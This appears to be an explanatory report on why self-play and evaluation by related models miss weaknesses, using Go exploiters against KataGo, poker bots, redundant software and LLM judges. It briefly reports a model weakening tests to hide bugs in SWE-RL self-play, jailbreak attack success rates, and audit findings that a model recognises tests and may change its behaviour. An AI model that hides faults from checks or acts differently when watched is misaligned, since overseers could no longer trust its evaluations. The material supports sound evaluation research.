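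The program did worse in unfamiliar positions. It matched the solver in only 59% (33 of 56) of the Connect Four positions that Kong and colleagues had reached by random moves. An opponent who can steer the game into unusual positions would therefore face a weaker player than the self-play games suggest.

Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. On the larger Chomp board, the program's moves now matched perfect play in all 60 games and in 83% of randomly reached positions. The same kind of network could therefore learn to play much better than it had learned to through self-play alone, but developers have no such solver for most real tasks.

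### Tron players meet the public

Researchers had seen self-play fail in this way by the 1990s. A group at Brandeis University studied Tron, a game based on a scene in the 1982 film. Two players move around an arena, leaving walls behind them, and the first to crash loses. In *Animal-Animat Coevolution* (1998), Funes, Sklar and colleagues describe how programs that evolved by playing each other often settled into a "live and let live" strategy. Both programs drew tight spirals as far from each other as possible, which kept them from learning a better strategy.

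The group therefore put the game on the internet in September 1997 and let visitors play against a population of 100 programs. After each round of games, the server replaced the ten programs that had done worst against people with ten from a separate population. These new programs had trained by playing other programs, including the 15 that had done best against people. In the first 82 days, visitors played 37,295 games, and the programs' win rate rose from roughly 28% to 55%.

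The raw win rate is a rough measure because the mix of visitors kept changing. *Human-Machine Coevolution*, part of Funes's later thesis on the project, describes a statistical rating for comparing the players. Elsewhere in the thesis, Funes reports that on this scale the system initially ranked below 70% of human players and ended among the best 5%.

The programs that did best against other programs were usually unremarkable against people. Some were good, though, so the two skills were related. Funes adds in *Adapting to the Real Problem* that self-play produced programs ranging from excellent to terrible against people. He thinks the system reached expert level because games against people selected the good ones.

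Self-play had produced those good programs too, but internal results weren't a reliable way to identify them. A developer in the same position would benefit from using an internal pool to generate candidates and outside opponents to choose among them.

### Partners instead of opponents

The spiralling Tron programs had in effect become partners. In cooperative games, self-play can produce agents that cooperate perfectly with copies of themselves but badly with everyone else.

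Suppose one player sees which of five objects is the target and sends one of five signals, and the other player must pick the right object. In this game, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 codes work perfectly, and nothing favours one over another. Self-play settles on one of them, and the pair then scores 100%. Agents from two separate training runs learn their codes independently, so when they are paired they agree on average on only one signal in five, which is no better than guessing.

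Tests against more checkpoints from the same run may not reveal the problem, because later checkpoints will usually share the code. A developer can reveal it without outsiders by pairing agents from separate runs. But if all the runs use the same software, the agents may share conventions that people don't, and then only tests with people would help.

In the card game Hanabi, a well-known example, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other a limited number of hints. Self-play agents have come close to the maximum score of 25 when playing with copies of themselves. With agents from other runs of the same training program, they have scored only a few points because they had learned to use the hints as a private code.

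Research on Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen, has been more encouraging. In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that self-play agents did much worse with people than with their copies, partly because they played as if people would act like those copies. Two years later, a team at DeepMind got better results with people by training an agent with many partners from separate self-play runs, including unskilled early checkpoints. That training used no human data, so a developer's own pool of agents can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners if the pool is varied enough. The team still had to test the agent with people to find out that the training had worked.

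In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete but depend on each other's support. In 2021, Facebook's researchers trained an agent to play it entirely by self-play. Their method reached superhuman strength in a two-player version, but in the full game the agent's strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. Researchers at the company later had much more success against people by penalizing play that strayed too far from human play.

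In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy, and some self-play methods provably approach one under suitable conditions. This guarantee doesn't extend to games with partners or several rivals, where a strategy that works perfectly among copies can still fail with strangers who follow a different convention.

### What makes progress carry over

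Progress is more likely to carry over when the skill doesn't depend on the opponent, as with much of the mushroom harvesting in Minecraft. It also helps if a player's success is determined by something outside the pool.

Software repair can meet both conditions. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one language model play two roles. One role was to put a bug into a real software project and weaken the project's tests to hide it. The other was to repair the code so that the full tests passed. The model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It did better than the same model trained on problems and tests that people had prepared. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play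 training never did, so the model had not simply learned the test format.

Running the tests gave the model a standard that its two roles couldn't set between themselves. The software projects also contained a great deal of human knowledge. Wei and colleagues argue that without such material, self-play can't take a model beyond the rules of its environment and what it already knows. They compare such a model to a person with only a Python interpreter to learn from, who could master every detail of the language but would not learn what large, real programs contain.

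Using real code did not guarantee useful practice. When Wei and colleagues just asked the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes from which the repairer learned little. The repairer learned more when they told the model to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. Rewarding the model for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference. But letting it keep producing new bugs worked better than training only on a fixed collection from earlier self-play.

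Varied opponents can make up for some of what self-play leaves out. For instance, OpenAI trained its Dota 2 systems with randomised units and against older versions of themselves, which gave them practice in situations that their newest versions would seldom have created.

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write programs for competitive games and revise them between matches. The agents did not train by self-play, but their results depended on which opponents they practised against. In all three games, an agent that practised only against the four top-ranked programs did worse than agents that chose their own opponents, met gradually stronger ones or drew them at random.

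Yang and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from recordings of other players' matches instead of its own. In the game Miracle, the agent reached 15th place after studying other players' matches and 26th after studying its own. In AntWar, it reached 5th place using its own matches but only 19th using those of others. Other players' matches can contain ideas an agent would not have found by itself, but they don't show how its own program fails.

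## How badly can a top-rated system be beaten by an opponent built to beat it?

The outside opponents in the experiments so far were mostly random players, scripted bots, language models and people. Some of the people, such as the Dota players, looked hard for weaknesses, but none could practise against a frozen copy of the system for a million games. An *exploiter*, which is an agent trained only to beat one particular system, can practise that much, and it doesn't have to play well against anyone else.

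An exploiter's results give a lower bound on a system's exploitability. A failed exploiter shows much less, since a better one might have succeeded.

### Training an exploiter against KataGo

KataGo looked like a hard target because it had learned by self-play and its strongest network had trained for the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100, a graphics processor for AI work. Wang and colleagues gave their exploiter a much smaller network with random starting values and had it play against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning. The exploiter trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

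When the exploiter looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers needed to be able to run that network on any position, but didn't need to see the numbers inside it. Anyone with a copy of the program can run it this way. During the games, the exploiter could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The researchers started the exploiter against weak early checkpoints from KataGo's archive, because a beginner learns little from losing every game to a superhuman program. They moved it to a stronger checkpoint whenever it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the strongest network, they increased KataGo's look-ahead in steps. Go programs measure look-ahead in *visits*, roughly the number of positions they examine before each move.

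The first successful exploiter was trained with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It took advantage of the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules in these games, an empty area earns points only if a single colour surrounds it. KataGo would pass while a few of the exploiter's hopeless stones were still inside its territory. The exploiter then passed too, ending the game, and KataGo's territory didn't count. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by 86.

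Wang and colleagues defend counting these losses, even though human players would have agreed to take the hopeless stones off the board. They say that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play. But the exploiter stopped winning once KataGo used 32 visits per move, and a hand-written ban on early passing defeated it completely. A test needing far fewer resources would also have exposed the problem. Playing without look-ahead, one checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to a player making random moves.

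Wang and colleagues then trained a second exploiter against KataGo with the ban in place. This used 14% as much compute as training KataGo and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

| KataGo's visits per move | Ban on early passing | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
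| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, but its exploitability at that setting was at least 0.91 out of a possible 1. The opponent's win rate at ten million visits was measured over 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. At that setting, a single move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

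More look-ahead helped KataGo, but it is unlikely to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. Even when it searched a billion positions, it chose a losing move in all five.

### A ring of stones

The second exploiter won by inducing a mistake that a casual player could avoid. In Go, stones of one colour connected along the board's lines form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point beside it. A player who notices the danger in time can often save the group by connecting it to a safe one or by capturing some of the surrounding stones.

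The exploiter first places a small group of stones where they look doomed. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones gradually form a ring. The exploiter then builds a second, looser line around the outside. KataGo is strong in that part of the board, so it ignores many of these moves. Eventually the exploiter's inner and outer stones trap the ring between them, and the exploiter captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

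In one game the team analysed, the exploiter started the inner group on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, and even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

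Wang and colleagues also showed that the ring shape itself distorts KataGo's evaluation. In one position from a real game, they changed the colour of a single stone, which broke the ring. The change barely affected the score and did not affect which stones were safe, but it greatly changed KataGo's evaluation.

KataGo's copies share its blind spot about rings. Rings are rare in normal play, and a copy that misjudges a ring as safe is unlikely to attack it, so self-play gave KataGo little practice at defending them.

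Stronger KataGo networks weren't always harder to exploit. Partway through training, the exploiter was consistently beating the strongest network playing without look-ahead, but doing worse and worse against a very early, weak checkpoint. The team's Go expert suspected that the weak checkpoint made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save it.

### A champion's conqueror that loses to novices

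By the Elo formula, the exploiter's 97.3% score against KataGo would make it about 620 points stronger. But one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it comfortably. It also played over 2,300 games against the public in a month on KGS, an online Go server, and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. It had no accurate model of its human opponents, which may explain some of its losses, but it clearly wasn't a strong player. KataGo beats novices, so the three form a cycle. Such cycles should be rare near the top of the skill range if Czarnecki and colleagues are right.

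The exploiter had trained only against KataGo, yet it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF, the frozen program from the Leela Zero comparison. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs, and the exploiter was still using KataGo's network to predict their moves.

People made the attack much more effective. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several more programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt.

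### Repairs that worked until the next exploiter

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with rings, which he selected by hand from the exploiter's games. The repair worked well against that exploiter, which by May 2023 was winning only 5.9% of its games against KataGo without look-ahead and had lost all 400 games in a test with look-ahead.

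Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further against repaired versions of KataGo. Its win rate against them rose back to 47% at 4,096 visits, and it won 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings. Its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had partly specialised in beating the repaired versions instead.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough repairs would hold. They examined later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more and more ring positions. They also put KataGo through nine rounds of a contest in which it learned to beat the latest exploiter and then a new exploiter learned to beat it. Finally, they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. They trained new exploiters against all of these:

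| Program | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (another exploiter) | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds (another exploiter) | 512 | 81% |
| Program with a different network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack that didn't involve rings. KataGo gave away two stones when it needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though its network's input includes which moves that rule forbids. Wu added positions from this attack and from the 65% one to KataGo's training in February 2024. The May 2024 network still lost most of its games to an exploiter that used a larger, longer ring.

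After nine rounds, KataGo could reliably beat the exploiters from all the earlier rounds as long as it used some look-ahead. A developer that used those exploiters as a test suite would have seen excellent results, but the suite would have become another closed pool. The last exploiter in the series still won 42% of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits. Another exploiter, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits and took less than 5% as much compute to train as the KataGo version it attacked. All these exploiters used rings, with slight differences in shape that hardly matter to a human.

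Tseng and colleagues built the program with a different network to test an explanation from Wu. He had suggested that KataGo's type of network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, learns to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. The new program instead used a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers estimated that it played at the level of the best humans when it had enough look-ahead, but it was still vulnerable to rings. They now suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program whose only opponent has the same strengths and evaluates positions the same way may never explore the situations that both misjudge. They don't rule out that a much larger transformer would do better.

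The repairs did increase the compute needed for attacks. The exploiter that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and more training no longer helped it. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, which leaves open the possibility that a large enough collection of attacks would eventually cover every attack. But the attacks are hard to find. In the nine-round contest, training the exploiters took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

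Methods that find weaknesses with less computation would therefore help defenders as well as attackers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for situations an agent handles badly and does not require training an opponent first. Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo networks only up to the one from May 2024. If a later network beat the 2024 exploiters, that would be weak evidence that it is safe, because the repaired networks had also beaten the exploiters that came before them.

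### The better player was easier to exploit

Timbers and colleagues independently attacked DeepMind's AlphaZero with a similar method, and their results suggest that KataGo's weakness against rings was not an oddity of one program. They trained two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the network learned to estimate who was winning. One version won about 77% of the games between the two, a lead of 207 Elo points. Yet an exploiter won roughly 40% of its games against this stronger version, compared with 20% against the weaker one.

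A developer that chose between these versions by playing them against each other would have picked the more vulnerable one. The 20% and 40% are only lower bounds, however. Timbers and colleagues raised the exploiter's win rate to around 90% by starting its training against an AlphaZero that barely looked ahead and increasing the look-ahead in stages. Wang and colleagues interpret the same experiment as showing a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without look-ahead and 65% at its full setting of 800 simulations per move. The comparison between the two versions is best taken as a sign of which was easier to exploit with a given amount of training.

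It isn't certain that this AlphaZero was superhuman, because it had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength by comparing it with three reference points through chains of other programs. The estimates ranged from about the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than any human.

### Poker bots with almost equal scores

Research teams enter their poker programs in a yearly competition. In the 2016 contest for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the top three programs played almost evenly against one another. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a *big blind*, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Slumbot, the runner-up, lost to the winner by about 12 thousandths per hand, and every match among the top three was decided by less than 24 thousandths per hand.

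In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested the bots that came second and third, along with two earlier entries from the University of Alberta. Their method, *local best response*, needs no training. It plays ordinary hands against a bot and tracks how likely the bot is to hold each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. After each of the bot's actions, it multiplies each probability by how often the bot would take that action with those cards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the bot raises, for instance, the hands it usually raises with become more likely.

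To choose its own action, the method assumes that nobody will bet again after the bot's next response. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the method has a 40% chance of holding the better hand at the end. Checking is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. Suppose also that the bot would fold 60% of its possible hands to a bet of 10, and that the method would beat the remaining hands 25% of the time. Betting is then worth

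0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5 chips

so the method bets, even though it probably has the worse hand.

Every bot that Lisý and Bowling tested lost multiple big blinds per hand to this simple procedure. That is far more than a player would lose by folding every hand, which gives up only the forced bets, an average of 0.75 big blinds. Slumbot lost as much as 4.02 big blinds per hand, more than 300 times what it had lost to the winner of the competition.

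Different teams built these bots, so the competition wasn't limited to one developer's own versions, but the leading bots shared a basic design. They worked out a strategy for a simplified game of poker, in which similar hands were treated as identical and only a few bet sizes were allowed, and then applied it to the real game. Lisý and Bowling found that most of the exploitability they could trace came from treating similar hands as identical. The competition couldn't show how exploitable this made the leading bots, because they all did it. Lisý and Bowling did not test the winner, whose team couldn't take part in time, but they expected it to be highly exploitable too.

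Slumbot's results also show that a weak attack can miss most of a system's weakness. When the method could only fold or call, it won 522 thousandths per hand, which would make Slumbot look safer than a player who always folds. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, it won 763. It won 4,020 when it could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips, and only from the third of the four betting rounds. The general-purpose exploiter that Timbers and colleagues built had the same two bet sizes but could use them in any round, and it won 1,259 against a reconstruction of Slumbot.

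### What if the attacker has no copy to practise on?

All these researchers could study their targets as much as they liked. KataGo is free to download, Timbers and colleagues had the AlphaZero networks, and local best response requires the bot's probabilities for every hand it might hold. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a developer might reasonably put more weight on ordinary results if outsiders have too little access to probe its system.

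A company that runs its program on its own servers can make a weakness harder to find. It can limit how many games each customer plays, look for suspicious patterns and change the program before an attacker has finished training. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this sort, in which the system keeps updating as people try to exploit it. An attack that needs a million games and the network's response to any position would then be much harder to develop.

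Exploiting a known weakness takes far less access than finding one. Pelrine didn't need KataGo's network to beat it. The players who beat FineArt couldn't download it, but they had learned the trick from attacks on an open program. Keeping a system private therefore offers less protection if a similar system is public, particularly if both were trained in the same way. A developer has full access to its own system, so the objection about access gives it no reason to skip the test.

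### Does it matter if nobody plays like that?

KataGo had been public for about three years when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, and as far as the researchers know, none of them had found these weaknesses. The weaknesses barely affect someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. Its average strength matters more to such a user, and the exploiter's results don't reduce that strength.

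The ring mistake went undiscovered for three years in an open pool, which also counts against relying on ordinary outsiders as testers. Finding it took opponents that were deliberately searching for a weakness and had the computing power to do so.

How often an attack is used depends on what opponents know, and that can change quickly. Suppose the Go company's program loses 1% of its ordinary games and 95% of games against anyone who uses a certain trick. If the trick comes up once in 10,000 games, the program loses about 1.01% overall. If someone publishes the trick and one opponent in ten starts using it, the same program loses 10.4%. A certification based on the first figure would hold only while the trick stayed obscure, which probably wouldn't be long if prizes or money depended on the games.

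### From board games to other systems

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The 95.7% and 14% figures can't be applied to a medical program or a language model, which may fail more often, less often or in different ways. But the Go and poker results do refute the general assumption that a system strong enough to beat all its usual opponents must be hard to exploit. A developer that relies on this assumption in another field needs evidence from that field.

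*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training a language model against another model that tries to make it produce harmful answers. The researchers then tested the trained model with established attacks that adapt to their target. The success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for one attack that writes readable prompts, and from 48.8% to 10.0% for another. For a third, which adds machine-chosen strings of text, it fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. The training clearly helped against attacks that differed from the one used in training, although the third attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

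But those attacks were established methods, and a determined attacker can design a new one to get past the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) argues this about malicious instructions hidden in the material AI agents read.

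## Can a language model be tested by models of its own family?

A language model's answers can't be scored automatically the way a game can, so someone has to decide whether they are correct, helpful or dangerous. Developers' models produce far more test answers than people can read, so much of the scoring is now done by a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's outputs. Models also write test questions and play the users who ask them. If these models come from the developer's own family, most of the evaluation pool is internal, including the judge.

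### An audit that models carry out

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists an automated behavioural audit among its main evidence on alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model probes the target model in a simulated situation. The investigator can write the target's instructions, play the user, make up the results of the target's tools, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the target on roughly 30 dimensions, such as safety and honesty.

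At half an hour per session, a person would need 1,150 hours to get through them all, well over half a working year. Anthropic can repeat the audit for every new model and compare the scores. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In September, it reported a slight regression for Mythos 5.1. Occasional drops in the scores are reassuring, because a test that every new model passed more easily than the last would be hard to trust.

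How far such an audit counts as testing within the family depends on which models act as investigator and judge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a clearer case, in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its models.

A target may also notice that a scenario is simulated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high for evaluation awareness, against 32% for Opus 5. A high score means the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The scores also came from a judge, after an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity had reviewed each transcript.

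### Why separate versions fail on the same inputs

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft and nuclear reactors had a similar problem decades ago. One proposal was to have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and use the majority output. If each version failed on 1% of inputs and the failures were independent, two versions would both fail on only 0.01% of inputs.

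Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that figure is usually too low. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs teams might write that fail on input x, which is a measure of how difficult x is. Two separately written programs then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

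If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In practice, then, versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that build them never speak to each other.

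Suppose each version fails 90% of the time on the hardest 1% of inputs and 0.1% of the time on the rest:

average failure rate = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1%

probability that both fail = 0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.8%

That is about 80 times the 0.01% expected if the versions failed independently, and it means that when one version fails, the other also fails about 81% of the time. If both versions gave the same wrong answer whenever they failed together, a developer using one to check the other would miss about four in five failures, rather than the one in a hundred expected under independence. If their wrong answers differed, comparing them would at least show that something was wrong.

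Adding versions to a majority vote helps less when the versions tend to fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs. To fail less than once in a billion inputs, a majority vote would need five versions if they failed independently, but seventeen under the pattern of difficulty they assumed across inputs. Adding versions can also make the vote more likely to fail on inputs where most programs fail. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails 65% of the time and a majority of nine fails 73% of the time.

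Developing two programs by different methods can make them less likely to fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes an extension of the formula to this case, which replaces the variance with the covariance between how hard inputs are for one method and how hard they are for the other. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. This is the best theoretical argument for testing a model with an unrelated one.

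The formula assumes that each version is drawn independently from the possible programs. Two checkpoints from one training run are more like a single draw with small changes, so they may share even more failures than the formula predicts.

### Agreement as a stopping point

Comparing versions with each other can become less useful as the developer fixes the errors it reveals, because the errors the versions share remain. Suppose program A fails on inputs 1 to 10 out of 1,000, program B fails on inputs 6 to 15, and they give identical wrong answers on inputs 6 to 10. Their outputs differ on inputs 1 to 5 and 11 to 15, and the developer fixes all ten errors. Each program's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but both still fail on inputs 6 to 10. Further comparison can't find these failures because the programs now agree on every input.

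Popov and Littlewood describe a worst case for testing two versions against each other, in which each version improves but a system built from both does not. They also show that running the same test suite on both versions tends to make their remaining failures more alike than running a separate suite on each. A developer may still prefer one large suite for both, since it removes more faults from each.

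### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested independence directly. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

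In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran each of the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that earlier researchers had tested heavily. Six of the 27 never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 cases. They failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

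The shared faults came from mistakes that people easily make. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't reliable when a computer rounds its numbers. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams geographically didn't prevent these faults. The version written by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other versions.

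Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and did not show that using several versions is useless. But the result is strong evidence against a money-saving idea they describe, which was to run two versions on many cases and treat every answer they agreed on as correct. A developer that accepts an answer because a second model approves of it makes much the same assumption.

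### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from overlapping collections of text and many have similar designs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

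Coming from the same company raised models' agreement by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after adjusting for factors such as accuracy. Nearly all the models tended to agree, and sharing a company increased this only modestly. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A judge from another company may therefore become a weaker safeguard as models improve.

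Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Suppose an older model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A newer model gets those 80 right and 10 more, while a weak one gets 70 of those 80 right and no others. When the older model and another are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that match the older model's key |
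|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 90 | 80 + 6 = 86 |
| Weak model | 70 | 70 + 12 = 82 |

Using the key shrinks a 20-point gap to 4 points. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves and overrated less accurate ones, sometimes by much more if the model was related to the judge. This is a problem for a developer who uses an older model to judge its better successor, because the judge can't mark a correct answer right when it gets the question wrong itself.

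Models often make the same errors in specialised subjects too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures probably overstate how much the models' faults overlap, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure also comes from earlier research, so the questions may not have been comparable.

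### What a panel of judges is worth

A developer worried about one judge's errors might use several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three language tasks. In one, the judges decided whether a sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. On that task the average correlation was 0.391. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is then

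k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count for only about 2.6 independent votes. On one task, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong.

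Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may be defensible. But the judges were also worth only about two votes on an easier task, where the panel was right 93% of the time. A developer wouldn't know which judge was best without human labels to compare them with.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined whether choosing a judge from another family reduces the errors that two models share. They gave 15 models true and false claims and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type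 of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

Their formula explains why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p and q, and r is the correlation between these errors, then

share both accept = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Suppose the model under test and its judge each accept 10% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2% of false claims. An equally accurate judge from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 3.3%. A more accurate judge from the same family, which accepts only 5% of false claims, lowers it to 2.9% even if the correlation stays at 0.36. A developer choosing a judge should therefore consider accuracy before family, though ideally it would measure both accuracy and error correlation.

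### Judges that favour themselves and their relatives

Everything described so far could happen with an impartial judge that makes mistakes, but judges can also be biased. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines *self-preference* as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. A judge that rates its own answers highly may be right that they are better, so researchers need another standard to check its ratings against.

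*UDA* (2025) used the ratings of other judges. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, judges' self-preference ranged from −38% to +90%. Because some judges underrated themselves, a developer has to measure the bias of the judge it uses rather than subtract a standard correction.

A model judging answers may favour its own even when the name of the model that wrote each one is hidden. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often recognise their own text, and models that recognised it better also favoured it more. A judge might also recognise and favour the style of a closely related model.

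*Preference Leakage* (2025) studied such relationships. One model wrote training examples for a student model, and a judge then scored the student's answers. The researchers measured how much the judge leaned towards the student trained on its own or a relative's examples:

| How the judge was related to the model that wrote the examples | Average bias |
|---|---|
| They were the same model | 23.6% |
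| The writer was descended from the judge | 19.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series | 2.8% |

Sharing a brand name mattered much less than copying or descent. A developer that uses its previous model both to write training examples for the next one and to judge it is in the worst position in the table. An older model from a different series that had no part in the training would be a much better judge.

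A model trained on another model's answers can acquire that model's traits, even when the answers don't mention them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained teacher models to hold certain value preferences, then trained student models on the teachers' answers to ordinary tasks such as school mathematics. The students' preferences shifted towards their teachers', although the training material contained no questions about opinions.

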